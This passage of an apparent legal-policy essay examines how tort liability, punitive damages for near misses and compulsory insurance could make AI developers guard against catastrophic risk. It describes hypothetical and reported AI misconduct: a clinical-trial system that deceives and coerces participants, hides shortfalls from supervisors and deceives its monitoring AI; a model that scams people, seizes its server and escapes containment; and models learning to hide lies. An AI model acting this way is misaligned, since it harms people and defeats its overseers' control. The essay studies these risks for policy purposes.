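These numbers go out of date quickly. In February 2026 Anthropic announced that it had raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, which makes a $20 billion judgment look much more manageable. But a high valuation doesn't ensure that a company could pay its victims. A start-up's main assets are its algorithms and its staff, who can leave, and investors may lose interest in a company whose model has just caused a disaster. Elon Musk's wealth is also a doubtful reason to think xAI could pay, since a company's owners are not ordinarily liable for its debts and Musk would have to choose to rescue it.

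Trout was surprised to conclude that a shortage of assets is not the main reason AI developers take too little care. In the simple model, a company cares only about the money it has now, but real companies also care about future profits, and their founders have ambitions that bankruptcy would end. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. The race for market share seems to Trout at least as important a cause as the shortage of assets.

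This is plausible for a loss of $20 billion, but Trout chose that sum because insurers could cover it, and catastrophes can cause larger losses. No developer could pay $5 trillion. Wanting to survive gives a company a reason to avoid any disaster that would ruin it, but no extra reason to limit the harm to $1 trillion rather than $5 trillion.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Routine harms can also exceed what a small developer can pay. Character.AI's parent company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, nine months after the settlement with Garcia. It had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

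In its filings, Character.AI blames its bankruptcy on high costs, "potential litigation related liabilities" and its dealings with regulators, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The lawsuits may have worsened its finances, but the company was losing a lot of money anyway. It spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of 2026, about $7 million a month, while its revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month.

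Bankruptcy pauses most private lawsuits against a company and makes the plaintiffs compete with its other creditors. Lenders with collateral are paid first, along with the lawyers and bankers who handle the case. People with claims for injury or death usually rank with ordinary unsecured creditors, who share what remains in proportion to what the company owes them. If $15 million remained for $60 million of unsecured claims, a family with a $4 million award would receive $1 million.

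Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the auction for the app with an offer of over $32 million, and Disney offered $20 million for a licence and some of the company's legal claims (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Only $24.7 million of the larger bid is cash (*Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction*, The News International, 2026). The sales would therefore raise at most about $45 million in cash, which is less than the company's debts even before fees. Injured users could not make up the difference by suing the buyers, because the company proposes to sell the assets "free and clear" of existing claims, as bankruptcy law often allows (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). A court hearing on the sales is due on 7 and 8 December.

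Plaintiffs may still be able to collect from other sources, such as any insurance the company bought. They can also sue other defendants, whom the company's bankruptcy does not ordinarily protect. Garcia sued Google and the two founders as well as the company, and a complaint by the Kentucky Attorney General also names the founders. Someone harmed by a start-up with no rich partner would have no defendant like Google to sue.

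Character.AI was already struggling when it banned minors from open-ended chats in October 2025, so the bankruptcy is not clear evidence that companies with little money take little care. A company that hopes to survive or find a buyer still has reasons to avoid scandal.

### When no court is left

A developer pays nothing if the catastrophe destroys the legal system, however large its assets. If courts would survive only half of the $5 trillion catastrophes in the earlier example, the developer's expected payment falls from $5 million to $2.5 million. For human extinction, the expected payment is zero.

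Weil points out that the people who run the company would die too, which they presumably want to avoid. But their own deaths are a tiny part of the loss. An executive who accepts a one-in-a-million chance of dying in exchange for a successful product launch may be making a reasonable choice about their own life while recklessly endangering everyone else.

Liability might still help indirectly. Trout argues that if smaller catastrophes have the same causes as extinction, precautions against them should lower both risks. Stronger security against theft, for instance, would help whether the thief went on to kill a thousand people or a billion. Liability would help less against a danger that appears only in models capable of overpowering every human institution, because no smaller accident would have given the developer a reason to prepare.

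### What a death costs a defendant

A developer that expects to pay enough in damages for each death will try to prevent deaths, even though money cannot restore a life. Deterrence depends on whether the amount reflects the loss.

In most US states, damages for a fatal injury do not include the value of the victim's remaining life to the victim. Close relatives can sue for wrongful death, which covers their own losses, such as the victim's financial support and often the victim's companionship. The estate can usually bring a second claim for the victim's losses before death, including medical bills and sometimes pain. Connecticut and New Mexico are among the few states that also allow damages for the lost life itself.

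US regulators value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. They derive such figures from what people will pay, or give up in wages, to reduce their own risk of death. Weil says tort awards tend to be lower, largely because they leave out the value people place on their own lives, and calls the omission a "weird quirk" that the law should fix. A $6 million safeguard that would prevent one death is worth buying if a life is valued at $10 million, but a developer that expects a $4 million judgment will not buy it. The gap is widest when someone dies instantly and has no dependants. It can also be wide for a child in a state that counts only the family's financial loss, which matters for the chatbot suits.

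Higher awards would give developers a better incentive to prevent routine harms, but they would also use up a developer's assets sooner. At $10 million per death, a $10 billion insurance policy covers 1,000 deaths. A developer whose model killed a million people would be bankrupt whether or not awards were raised.

Extinction would leave no relatives or estates to sue for the dead. It would also prevent the lives of everyone who would have been born later, and tort law gives no claim to people who never exist. Even counting only people alive today, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, or $80 billion at $10 million per death.

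### Asking a court to prevent the harm

Since damages for a catastrophe may come too late or not at all, a plaintiff might ask a court beforehand for an injunction, which is an order to do something or to stop doing it. The defendant's wealth hardly matters, because an injunction is meant to prevent the harm rather than pay for it.

To get an injunction before a full trial, a plaintiff usually has to show that they have a good chance of winning the case, that they are likely to suffer harm that money could not repair, that the order would prevent more hardship than it causes, and that it would benefit the public. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the US Supreme Court stressed that irreparable harm must be likely, not just possible. An AI catastrophe would be irreparable, but a plaintiff who could show only a 1 in 10,000 chance of one would not meet this requirement.

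Opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, sued in the United States because they feared it would create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. In 2010 the Ninth Circuit ruled against them, partly because a speculative fear of future harm did not entitle anyone to sue. A suit against an AI developer would start from a stronger position, because many AI researchers take the danger from AI seriously, whereas physicists had good reasons to think the collider was safe. But the plaintiffs would still need evidence about a particular model, and most of that evidence is inside the company.

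*Michigan v. US Army Corps of Engineers* (2011) is more encouraging for plaintiffs. Several states sought a court order for emergency measures to keep Asian carp, an invasive fish, from reaching the Great Lakes through Chicago's waterways. A federal appeals court accepted that a non-trivial chance of an irreversible invasion could be serious enough to justify an order, but it refused to issue one, largely because government agencies were already working on the problem. An AI developer could make the same argument, but it would be weak unless regulators were supervising the developer's models.

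Courts are better placed to order a specific repair than to halt a whole technology. If a model has escaped from a test environment, a plaintiff can cite that failure and ask the judge to keep similar models off the internet until the developer fixes its containment. The judge can understand such an order and check whether the developer obeys it. To stop all frontier development, a judge would have to weigh an uncertain catastrophe against the benefits to millions of users, and competitors abroad could continue. The four nonprofit groups that sued five developers in November 2026 are asking for something close to such a halt. They may avoid some of the problems of a tort suit by using California's unfair competition law, but a judge would still have to decide whether such a broad order was justified.

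### Suing over the risk itself

A plaintiff could instead seek money from the developer for exposing them to danger, before any harm occurs. In theory this would solve all three problems, because the developer would still have money to pay, the courts would still be open, and the potential victims would still be alive.

The main obstacle is that negligence law requires actual damage, and most courts do not count risk as damage. In *Metro-North Commuter Railroad v. Buckley* (1997), the US Supreme Court rejected a claim by a railway worker who had breathed asbestos dust for years but had no symptoms of disease. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), it held that people generally cannot get damages in federal court for a risk that has not materialised, unless the risk has caused them some separate harm. State courts do not have to follow that decision, but many are also reluctant to award damages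 for risk alone.

Some states make an exception for medical monitoring, allowing someone exposed to a toxic substance to recover the cost of regular check-ups even if they are not ill. The plaintiff typically has to prove that they had a significant exposure to a hazardous substance through the defendant's fault, that the exposure markedly raised their risk of serious disease, and that a test can detect the disease early enough to be useful. These requirements keep the claims manageable by identifying who is at risk and what the defendant should pay for.

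The risk of an AI catastrophe hardly fits this model. It falls on everyone, and no check-up would reveal whether a particular person was about to become a victim. Each person's share is also too small to hire a lawyer over. At $10 million per life, a one-in-a-million chance of death is worth $10. A class action for 340 million Americans would be worth $3.4 billion, enough to matter to any developer, but a court would have to accept that risk is an injury and then decide how large the risk was. Expert estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe differ so much that the award could plausibly be a thousand times larger or smaller.

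Claims for monitoring costs fit smaller exposures better. If a model broke into a hospital's computers and might have left hidden software behind, the hospital would need to search its systems, much as a worker exposed to asbestos needs a scan. The hospital could show who was at risk and what the search cost, although a court might still reject the cost as purely financial loss. A payment for the search would not cover the chance that the same model could have done something far worse. Weil proposes punitive damages, which would add a charge for that chance to a suit by someone already injured.

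## Punitive damages for near misses

Most damages in a tort suit compensate the plaintiff for a loss. Courts can add punitive damages, usually to punish outrageous conduct and deter others from it. Weil wants courts to use them to charge AI developers for catastrophes that could have happened but did not. If a model injured someone in a way that could easily have gone much worse, the developer would pay for the injury and also for the uninsurable risk it had taken.

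Weil's 2024 draft, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes punitive damages for near misses. Ramakrishnan lists the paper as forthcoming in the Oregon Law Review in 2027 under the title *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. After a near miss, the courts are still open, the developer is probably solvent, and an injured plaintiff can sue.

### The clinical trial

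Weil's main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky new drug. When the system cannot recruit enough participants honestly, it deceives or coerces people into taking part instead of telling its human supervisors about the shortfall. Some of these participants suffer severe side effects and sue. In Weil's fullest version, the system also deceives a simpler, more trusted AI system that was supposed to monitor it.

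The system was misaligned, meaning that it pursued something its makers and users did not intend, since nobody wanted it to lie to patients. This may have come to light only because its goals did not extend beyond the trial. A system with broader goals might have behaved well until it could escape human control. Weil argues that the people who deployed the system could not have been confident beforehand that it would fail in the milder way. They presumably would not have deployed it unless they thought it was aligned. A developer that could prove it knew the system's goals were narrow would have taken a smaller risk, but in the AXRP interview Weil doubts that developers could usually prove this.

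Suppose 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, and the jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $2 billion. Each participant would receive $100,000 in compensation and $20 million in punitive damages, so the developer would pay the full $2 billion in punitive damages.

### The formula

Those participants all had the same injury. For cases where injuries differ, Weil gives a formula in the forum post *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. A plaintiff's punitive award S is

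S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA).

The table defines the terms and gives each a value for a hypothetical case in which the model carried a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction. At $10 million per life, the expected harm is $80 billion.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| N | Expected harm from catastrophes too large for anyone to pay for | $80 billion |
| CP | This plaintiff's compensatory damages | $4 million |
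| CT | Total expected harm of the kind that courts can compensate | $400 million |
| EP | Elasticity of the catastrophic risk with respect to this plaintiff's injury | 0.2 |
| EA | Average elasticity across all the compensable injuries | 0.5 |

Elasticity measures how far precautions against an injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected harm also halve the risk of catastrophe, the elasticity is 1. If they cut that risk by only 10%, it is 0.2. For example, if a patient received the wrong dose because the model made a mistake, preventing such mistakes would reduce catastrophic risk somewhat, but less than preventing deception would.

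The plaintiff suffered 1% of the total loss, so the calculation starts with 1% of $80 billion, or $800 million. Multiplying that by the relative elasticity, EP/EA, of 0.4 gives an award of $320 million, which is 80 times the plaintiff's loss. Patients whom the model deceived would receive a larger multiple of their losses. If EA is an average weighted by the size of each loss, the awards to all the plaintiffs add up to N.

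This affects which precautions are worth paying for. Suppose the developer halves the compensable losses to $200 million without making extinction less likely. Punitive damages per dollar of loss then double, so the total stays at $80 billion. If the developer instead halves the chance of extinction, the total falls to $40 billion, even if just as many patients get hurt.

Because the formula uses only relative elasticity, it can produce odd results when every injury is only weakly related to the catastrophe. EP and EA are both tiny in that case, but their ratio can still be 1, and the plaintiffs still divide the full $80 billion. A court would need a separate rule to exclude such cases. Weil seems to assume one, since he would award punitive damages only where a company's efforts to avoid the smaller harm would tend to reduce the larger risk.

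Under the ordinary rules on damages for death, N would be zero for a quick and painless extinction. Weil told AXRP that a court that accepted the rest of his argument would probably reject that result.

### Recklessness and the Constitution

American courts would probably not award $320 million in such a case today. The Restatement reserves punitive damages for conduct that is outrageous because of an evil motive or reckless indifference to other people's rights. Weil thinks plaintiffs could seldom prove this in AI cases, but Ramakrishnan says a developer who knew of a highly significant risk and released the model anyway might well owe punitive damages. In the clinical trial, a jury might call the release reckless if the developer's own tests had shown the system deceiving people, but a developer who sincerely believed the system was aligned was at most careless.

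Weil would drop the requirement. He relies on a 1998 argument by the economists A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell. If a company pays for only one in four of the injuries it causes, perhaps because most victims never learn who hurt them, a court should charge four times the loss in the case it hears. The company then pays for the full harm it causes, on average, and its motives are irrelevant. Uninsurable catastrophes are an extreme version of this problem, because the company would pay for almost none of the harm.

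Courts have not adopted this approach since 1998, and Weil told AXRP that nobody should expect them to follow his advice either. He added that it would be strange for judges to change the rule only for AI. A state legislature could make that change, but legislatures that reform tort law nearly always make suing harder.

The US Constitution's guarantee of due process limits punitive damages, and a legislature cannot override that limit. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), a man discovered that his new car had been repainted before he bought it. The Alabama courts awarded him $4,000 for the car's lost value and $2 million in punitive damages. The US Supreme Court found the punitive award grossly excessive, partly because it was 500 times the loss. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Court rejected a $145 million punitive award against an insurer that had caused a $1 million loss. It declined to set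 a fixed limit, but said that few awards above a single-digit multiple of the loss would satisfy due process.

If punitive damages were limited to nine times the loss, the plaintiff in the extinction example would receive $36 million instead of $320 million. If all the victims received this maximum, the developer would pay $3.6 billion in punitive damages, or 4.5% of the $80 billion risk. The limit would remove most of the incentive that Weil wants to create.

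*Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) may be a bigger obstacle. The Supreme Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people who are not parties to the case. Nearly everyone an AI catastrophe would kill is outside the case. The best precedent for Weil is probably *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993), in which the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on a $19,000 loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim millions. But in *Williams* the Court said the potential harm had to be harm to the plaintiff. Even if a judge valued the plaintiff's own possible death at $10 million, a $320 million award would be 32 times that amount.

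These limits are somewhat flexible. The smoker's widow in *Williams* eventually kept a punitive award roughly 100 times the compensatory damages. Weil thinks a statute that announced the awards in advance might address much of the Court's concern about fair notice. That is plausible for the limit on multiples, since the Court in *Gore* said a defendant should be able to foresee how severe a penalty might be. A statute would help less with the limit in *Williams*, because notice does not make the absent victims parties to the case.

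### Damages for society

Catherine Sharkey justified large awards differently in *Punitive Damages as Societal Damages* (2003). She argued that some of what courts call punitive damages compensates for harm to people who are not in court. If a company cheats 1,000 customers and only one sues, the court could order it to pay for the others' losses too, with the money going to those customers or to a fund. Since the Supreme Court's objection in *Williams* was to punishment, judges might accept an award clearly designed as compensation.

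Weil could not easily use this justification, because Sharkey's absent victims have already suffered a loss. After a near miss, the people the catastrophe would have killed are alive and mostly unaware of it. Weil does agree that the injured plaintiff need not receive the whole award. His punitive damages are meant to deter, and deterrence depends on what the developer pays, not on who receives the money. Weil's draft would send part of the award to an AI safety fund. Georgia and Iowa already direct part of some punitive awards to the state or to a public fund. The plaintiff's share would still have to be large enough to pay the expensive experts needed to prove the size of the catastrophic risk.

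### How many near misses it takes

The developer in the extinction example would owe $80 billion in punitive damages. Few AI developers could pay that, so Weil's scheme does not eliminate the judgment-proof problem. It can still divide a very large expected loss into smaller payments, though how well this works depends on how often near misses happen.

Suppose a catastrophe would cost H and has probability p, and a near miss has probability q. The developer's expected payment equals the catastrophic risk, p × H, only if each near miss costs it p × H/q. If the most it can pay is Y, the largest catastrophe the scheme can fully cover is

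H = Y × q/p,

where q/p is the number of near misses for each catastrophe. In his magazine essay, Weil gives the cases of 1,000 near misses and 10. With the $10 billion that he takes as the approximate limit of insurance, the results are as follows.

| Near misses per catastrophe | Largest catastrophe covered | Equivalent deaths at $10 million each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $100 billion | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | $10 trillion | 1 million |
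| 8 million | $80 quadrillion | 8 billion |

The scheme could therefore cover a pandemic that killed a million people if there were 1,000 near misses for each such pandemic. It could cover extinction only if near misses were millions of times more common. A developer with more money could cover more, and Weil would let companies raise the $10 billion limit by showing they had bought larger insurance policies.

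This calculation also affects how a court should measure CT. Weil defines it as expected harm but suggests that a court could estimate it from the harm the system actually did, which can be very different. Suppose a near miss had a 10% chance of happening and would cause $400 million of harm, so the expected compensable harm was $40 million. If the court uses the actual $400 million, the developer pays $80 billion in one case out of ten, or $8 billion on average. To charge for the full risk, the court has to use $40 million, which raises the punitive damages to $800 billion.

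Weil thinks that if a law announces the awards in advance, the expectation of a near miss is enough to affect developers, even before they have had many. Ideally, developers would take such good precautions that no court ever had to make an award.

Besides the clinical trial, Weil describes a failed attempt to take control, in which a model scams people online to gather resources and perhaps takes over the server it runs on, but its operators manage to shut it down. The July 2026 intrusions show that near misses of this type can happen, though the intrusions differ in how much they reveal about larger dangers. Fixing the configuration error behind Anthropic's intrusions might do little to prevent a model from deliberately escaping human control, so EP could be low. The OpenAI escape seems more closely related to that danger.

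Near misses involving weapons may be less useful. If police arrest someone who has used a model to plan a biological attack before the attack happens, nobody has an injury to sue over. The chatbot suicide cases do have injured plaintiffs, but preventing such deaths would hardly reduce the risk of a pandemic. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, also warns that injuries correlated with uninsurable risks might be hard to find.

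A very capable model might give no warning, because it either behaves well or does something terrible and gets away with it. Weil replies that a slightly different model would probably produce near misses, so developers would still have reason to guard against such failures. He admits in *The limits of liability* (2024) that his scheme would not reduce risks that are unlikely to give warning. For those he would consider other policies, such as requiring government approval before release.

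### Estimating a catastrophe that did not happen

To apply the formula, a jury has to estimate N as it stood when the developer trained or deployed the model. The correct figure is what a reasonable person would have estimated with the information the developer had or should have had. Weil suggests basing the estimate on model evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it tends to behave. For each route to catastrophe, evaluators would estimate the chance that the model is able to take it, and the chance that it would do so if able. The total expected harm from these routes is a minimum for N, because the evaluators may have missed others.

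Suppose an expert thinks there is a 1% chance that a model could cause a $5 trillion disaster by a particular route, and a 1-in-1,000 chance that it would if it could. The route adds $50 million to N. If another expert puts the second probability at 1 in 10, the route adds $5 billion. The second probability seems especially hard to measure, because it concerns how a model would behave in a situation it has never encountered.

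The jury also has to avoid hindsight bias. Weil argues in his forum post that the estimate should not rise just because the accident happened, since the developer did not know it would happen. In the interview he adds that the accident may still show what the developer should have known. The distinction makes sense, but jurors who have just heard how a model tricked sick people may struggle to apply it.

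Weil points out that juries already put figures on pain and suffering, with help from experts on both sides. He also argues that any policy for reducing AI risk depends on some estimate of the risk, and that regulators have to make theirs before a failure has provided evidence about the model.

This is true, but a regulator often needs a much less precise estimate. Suppose a $20 million safeguard would remove the risk of a $5 trillion disaster. The safeguard is worth requiring if the risk exceeds 1 in 250,000. A regulator who thinks the risk is somewhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 can require it without deciding which figure is right. A jury has to choose a figure, because the award would be $5 billion at 1 in 1,000 and $50 million at 1 in 100,000.

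Weil's main answer to such errors is that they average out, but they don't when a developer can't pay the largest awards. If half of juries would award $1 billion and half $19 billion, the average award is $10 billion. A developer with only $10 billion would pay $1 billion half the time and $10 billion the other half, an average of $5.5 billion. Judges who reduced the highest awards would lower that average further.

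Trout expects courts' estimates to be ad hoc and highly variable. Trout also thinks developers might see good lawyers as a safer investment than safety research, and would have the government charge developers for the risk directly, before any accident.

The scheme could also make developers more reluctant to test their models, because their evaluations would be the plaintiff's best evidence of N. Ramakrishnan sees the same danger in tort suits generally. Regulators often require makers of other dangerous products to test them, but AI developers face much less regulatory pressure. Weil's definition of N includes what the developer should have known, so a company could not escape just by remaining ignorant. But the plaintiff would then have to show what the missing tests would have found.

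### Hanson's checklist

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a simpler calculation in his blog post *Foom Liability*. "Foom" refers to a scenario in which an AI system rapidly improves itself, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. Hanson is less worried about this than many people are, but he wanted a policy that would help a lot if the danger is real and cost little if it is not. He reasoned that such a specific disaster should have many near misses, for example an AI that tries to hide its plans and fails. Developers would be strictly liable for certain harms involving AI, and the damages would be

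D = (M + H) × Fⁿ.

H is the harm to the victims, and M and F are fixed numbers that policymakers would choose, with M above zero and F above one. The exponent n counts how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm:

- the AI was improving itself;
- it was acting as an agent;
- it could do a wide range of tasks;
- it deceived people intentionally;
- its owners monitored it negligently;
- its values changed greatly;
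- it fought its owners for control of itself;
- it stole property from others.

Suppose M is $1 million and F is 3. For a $4 million injury where none of the conditions applied, the developer would owe $5 million. The clinical-trial system might meet four of the conditions, since it was an agent, had a wide range of abilities, deceived people, and was poorly supervised. The developer would then owe 81 times as much, or $405 million. If all eight conditions applied, it would owe almost $33 billion.

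The jury would not have to estimate the chance of extinction. Weil told AXRP that Hanson wanted to limit the discretion of judges and juries, but Weil doubts the checklist would do so. Many of the conditions are matters of degree, so jurors would argue about whether a system was improving itself. Weil also thinks giving every condition the same weight is arbitrary. In the example, adding one condition triples the damages, whether the AI stole something or fought its owners for control.

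Hanson's calculation is only loosely related to the size of the risk, but a developer could predict its result more easily than a jury's estimate of N. M also ensures that a developer pays something for a near miss with hardly any victims, whereas Weil's formula yields no damages if no plaintiff has a loss. Weil accepts that a formula whose terms juries could easily estimate would be valuable, and that a legislature could enact one, but he doesn't think anyone has the technical knowledge to design a good one yet. Like Weil, Hanson would give much of the money to someone other than the victims.

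### Removing the warning without removing the danger

Punitive damages for near misses give developers a reason to prevent near misses, which is not always the same as preventing catastrophes. After the clinical trial, a developer could train its models to be honest, or it could stop them from contacting patients. The second precaution would prevent that kind of lawsuit but leave the model as deceptive as before. It might make the public less safe, because people would have less warning of the danger if the model looked harmless.

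Weil answers that under his formula a developer cannot lower its total punitive damages by reducing the smaller harms unless it eliminates them. He also argues that EP makes awards largest for injuries whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely, which would give developers the most reason to prevent those injuries.

The first answer holds only while the developer can pay the full award. Suppose N is $2 billion and a near miss has a 50% chance of happening. The punitive damages have to be $4 billion for the expected payment to equal N. If the developer suppresses most near misses and lowers the chance to 10%, the damages should rise to $20 billion. But if the developer can pay only $10 billion, its expected payment falls to $1 billion, so it saves $1 billion without making a catastrophe any less likely.

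The second answer depends on which precaution the court considers when it measures elasticity. The patients' injuries might have a high elasticity if the precaution is honesty training, but they would have almost none if it is blocking contact with patients. The court would have to work out which precaution the developer would choose, and blocking contact may well be cheaper.

Weil acknowledges that the cheapest ways to prevent small harms may reduce catastrophic risk by less, though he sees no strong reason to think this is likely. Deception seems a particular worry, because a developer that penalizes the lies it catches in training could teach the model to hide them better.

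### Chen and Hua's model

*Product Safety in the Age of AI* (Chen and Hua, 2024) reaches a related conclusion with an economic model of products, such as self-driving cars, in which a human user and an AI share control. Either can make a mistake that injures a third party. The AI also introduces a risk of harm so large that full liability is impractical. In the model, the AI can have too much autonomy, and research and development can make it safer.

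Since the company does not pay for the extreme risk, it has a reason to give the AI too much autonomy. Chen and Hua find that raising liability for ordinary accidents above the actual harm can correct this and leave society better off, even if it reduces the company's research. A well-designed rule can produce both the right level of autonomy and the right amount of research if the research lowers the AI's risks in general.

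Punitive damages for ordinary accidents don't reward a company for research that reduces only the extreme risk. Suppose a product causes $10 million of harm a year in ordinary accidents and $15 million in expected extreme harm. If courts charge the company 2.5 times the harm from ordinary accidents, it pays $25 million, the full cost of both. Research that halves both risks then saves the company $12.5 million, the same amount it saves society. But suppose $5 million of research would remove the extreme risk and leave ordinary accidents unchanged. The company would save nothing in damages, because it pays only when ordinary accidents happen, even though the research would spare society $15 million in expected harm.

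In the version published in The Economic Journal, Chen and Hua conclude that liability cannot be fully efficient in this case and that regulation limiting the extreme risk can do better. This supports Weil's general idea of charging more than the actual harm, but also shows why a fixed multiple is not enough.

In principle, Weil's formula avoids the problem because N should fall when a developer makes a catastrophe less likely. A company that removed the extreme risk would owe no punitive damages. But this works only if the court notices the improvement. If the jury relied on a rough estimate for the whole industry, a developer that had done the research would pay the same as one that had not, and Chen and Hua's result would apply to Weil's scheme too.

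## Compulsory insurance and a government backstop

Several scholars would require AI developers to buy liability insurance, as the law already requires of nuclear plant operators and most motorists. Their reason is that a developer would pay insurance premiums every year, whereas it owes punitive damages only after something has gone wrong.

Insurance compensates victims whom a bankrupt developer could not pay. It also makes the developer pay now for the risk of a future judgment, through a premium that can rise with the danger. Because the insurer loses money if the developer has an accident, it has a reason to inspect the developer's work.

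Suppose a developer with $200 million in assets has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $2 billion accident. The expected harm is $2 million a year, but the developer can lose only its $200 million, so its own expected loss is $200,000 a year. It does not buy a safeguard that costs $500,000 a year and halves the chance of an accident, because the safeguard would save it only $100,000. If the law makes the developer insure the full $2 billion, a premium that just covers the expected harm is $2 million a year. The safeguard would cut the premium to $1 million, so the developer has good reason to buy it.

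Compulsory insurance and a government backstop both depend on liability. Weil and Arnold (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, point out that a company that does not expect to owe damages has no reason to insure against them. Requiring it to buy a policy would not help, because the insurer would cover only what the company owed, so the premium would not reflect the harm the company might cause.

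### Moral hazard

The premium in the example falls only if the insurer can tell that the developer has installed the safeguard. If it can't, the developer pays $2 million with or without the safeguard, so it saves nothing by being careful. Without insurance, it would have spent up to $100,000 to halve the risk. This weaker incentive to take care when someone else bears the loss is called moral hazard.

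Insurers can limit moral hazard by making the policyholder pay the first part of any loss, inspecting its work, requiring certain safeguards, or refusing to pay if it broke the terms of the policy. Some also do research; US car insurers, for example, jointly fund an institute that rates how well cars protect people in a crash.

The evidence on whether these efforts outweigh moral hazard is mixed. Trout cites Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of oil and gas drilling, which found that compulsory insurance improved environmental outcomes, and a 2004 study by Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia, which found strong evidence of moral hazard from car insurance.

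### When insurance reduces harm

In a 2025 article, Trout tries to explain why insurance only sometimes makes an industry safer. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI systems and could profit from compulsory insurance. Trout says that the research came before the job and that the company did not fund it.

The framework starts with how careful companies would be without insurance. If they already took the right amount of care, insurance could only add moral hazard. The more their incentives fall short, the more an insurer could improve matters, though whether it does depends on the insurer, the risk and the market.

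Trout expects little improvement for product accidents, in which the victims are customers. People can stop buying a chatbot that gives them bad advice, and reviewers and public benchmarks help them notice. Outsiders have no such influence. For example, a model could escape from a test and shut down the computers of a hospital that was never a customer.

Catastrophes are also easier to neglect than frequent accidents. People tend to treat very small probabilities as zero, and managers who expect to leave within a few years have little reason to prepare for something that may never happen. In a race to build the most powerful system, the leader may be the company that most underestimates the danger. Trout adds that unprofitable start-ups may worry more about falling behind than about a rare accident.

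A developer pays the full cost of its own safety research, but competitors can copy the results. An insurer that covered every leading developer would benefit from the research whichever of them used it, and would have no stake in which developer outcompeted the others.

However, premiums alone would not correct all these incentives. As Trout acknowledges, a developer in a race faces much the same trade-off whether it pays for expected accidents through premiums or damages. The argument therefore depends on insurers doing more than collecting premiums, for example by funding research, enforcing safety rules and refusing to cover reckless projects.

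Trout finds that insurers are most likely to do this if they specialise in one industry. Mutuals, which are insurers owned by their policyholders, have the best records. An insurer with no competitors also has more reason to invest in safety, because no rival can use its research to win its customers.

An insurer's incentive to reduce harm also depends on the liability rule. Under negligence, courts often compare a company with the rest of its industry, so an insurer that covers the whole industry can limit claims by keeping safety standards low. If its research produced a better safeguard, policyholders that hadn't adopted it might start losing lawsuits. Under strict liability, the insurer would pay for the harm whatever the industry's standards were, so it would gain from reducing that harm. Trout therefore prefers strict liability for catastrophes.

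### Two designs for a mandate

Trout compares a poorly designed mandate with a better one.

| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that use their models | A few developers of the most advanced models |
| Harms | A wide range, including small product accidents | Named catastrophes |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
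| Exclusions | Allowed | Not allowed for major dangers such as biological weapons or infrastructure failure |
| Eligible insurers | Almost any, including a developer's own subsidiary | Independent insurers with high financial ratings |

Under the broad mandate, Trout expects several insurers to compete, do little to study the risk, and set prices based on claims as they come in. That can work for frequent small accidents, but not for a catastrophe that might happen once. The insurers would also exclude catastrophes if they could. The largest companies would insure themselves through captives, subsidiaries that cover only their parent company. A captive has little independence and no reason to consider the safety of the whole industry.

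The narrow mandate would probably require more coverage than the ordinary market could supply. Insurers told Trout that a few of them might cover several hundred million dollars for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of that amount. At those rates, a $300 million policy would cost $18 million to $30 million a year, compared with $150,000 to $1.5 million at typical rates for cyber insurance. Trout expects the market to fail for coverage above about $500 million.

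Trout would use this shortage to push developers into forming a mutual. They would elect its board, lend it engineers and share any surplus. If developers refused, the government could make insurance companies form a joint pool, which would probably charge more. Either body would be the only insurer for these risks, and providing $2 billion of cover per developer would give it a strong reason to study the risks.

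This design seems much better than the broad one, but a $2 billion policy does not put a realistic price on the largest disasters. In the earlier example, a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $5 trillion catastrophe meant an expected harm of $500 million, but the insurer would expect to pay only $200,000 because its payout is capped at $2 billion. It might charge many times that to allow for uncertainty, and the premium would still be far too low. Nearly all the benefit would therefore have to come from inspections and safety rules. Trout responds that spending on safety probably stops rising much once the possible loss is large enough.

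A mutual would also give developers power over their competitors. If insurance were compulsory and only the mutual sold it, the mutual could stop a company from training a model by refusing it coverage. That would be useful if the model were dangerous, but rivals might refuse for other reasons. Federal law exempts much of the insurance business from antitrust rules, but the exemption does not cover boycotts, so the mutual could not exclude a developer arbitrarily.

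### The nuclear precedent

The main model for this proposal is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Electricity companies were reluctant to build nuclear reactors without affordable insurance, and insurers would not provide it. The Act required operators to carry insurance. It also capped their liability to encourage private investment, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

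Insurance coverage for large reactors has two layers. The table uses the amounts that the Congressional Research Service (CRS 2025) reported in February 2025.

| Source of money | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Primary insurance for the site | One policy | $500 million |
| Payments from all reactor operators | 95 reactors × $158.0 million | $15.0 billion |
| Possible 5% surcharge on those payments | 95 reactors × $7.9 million | $0.75 billion |
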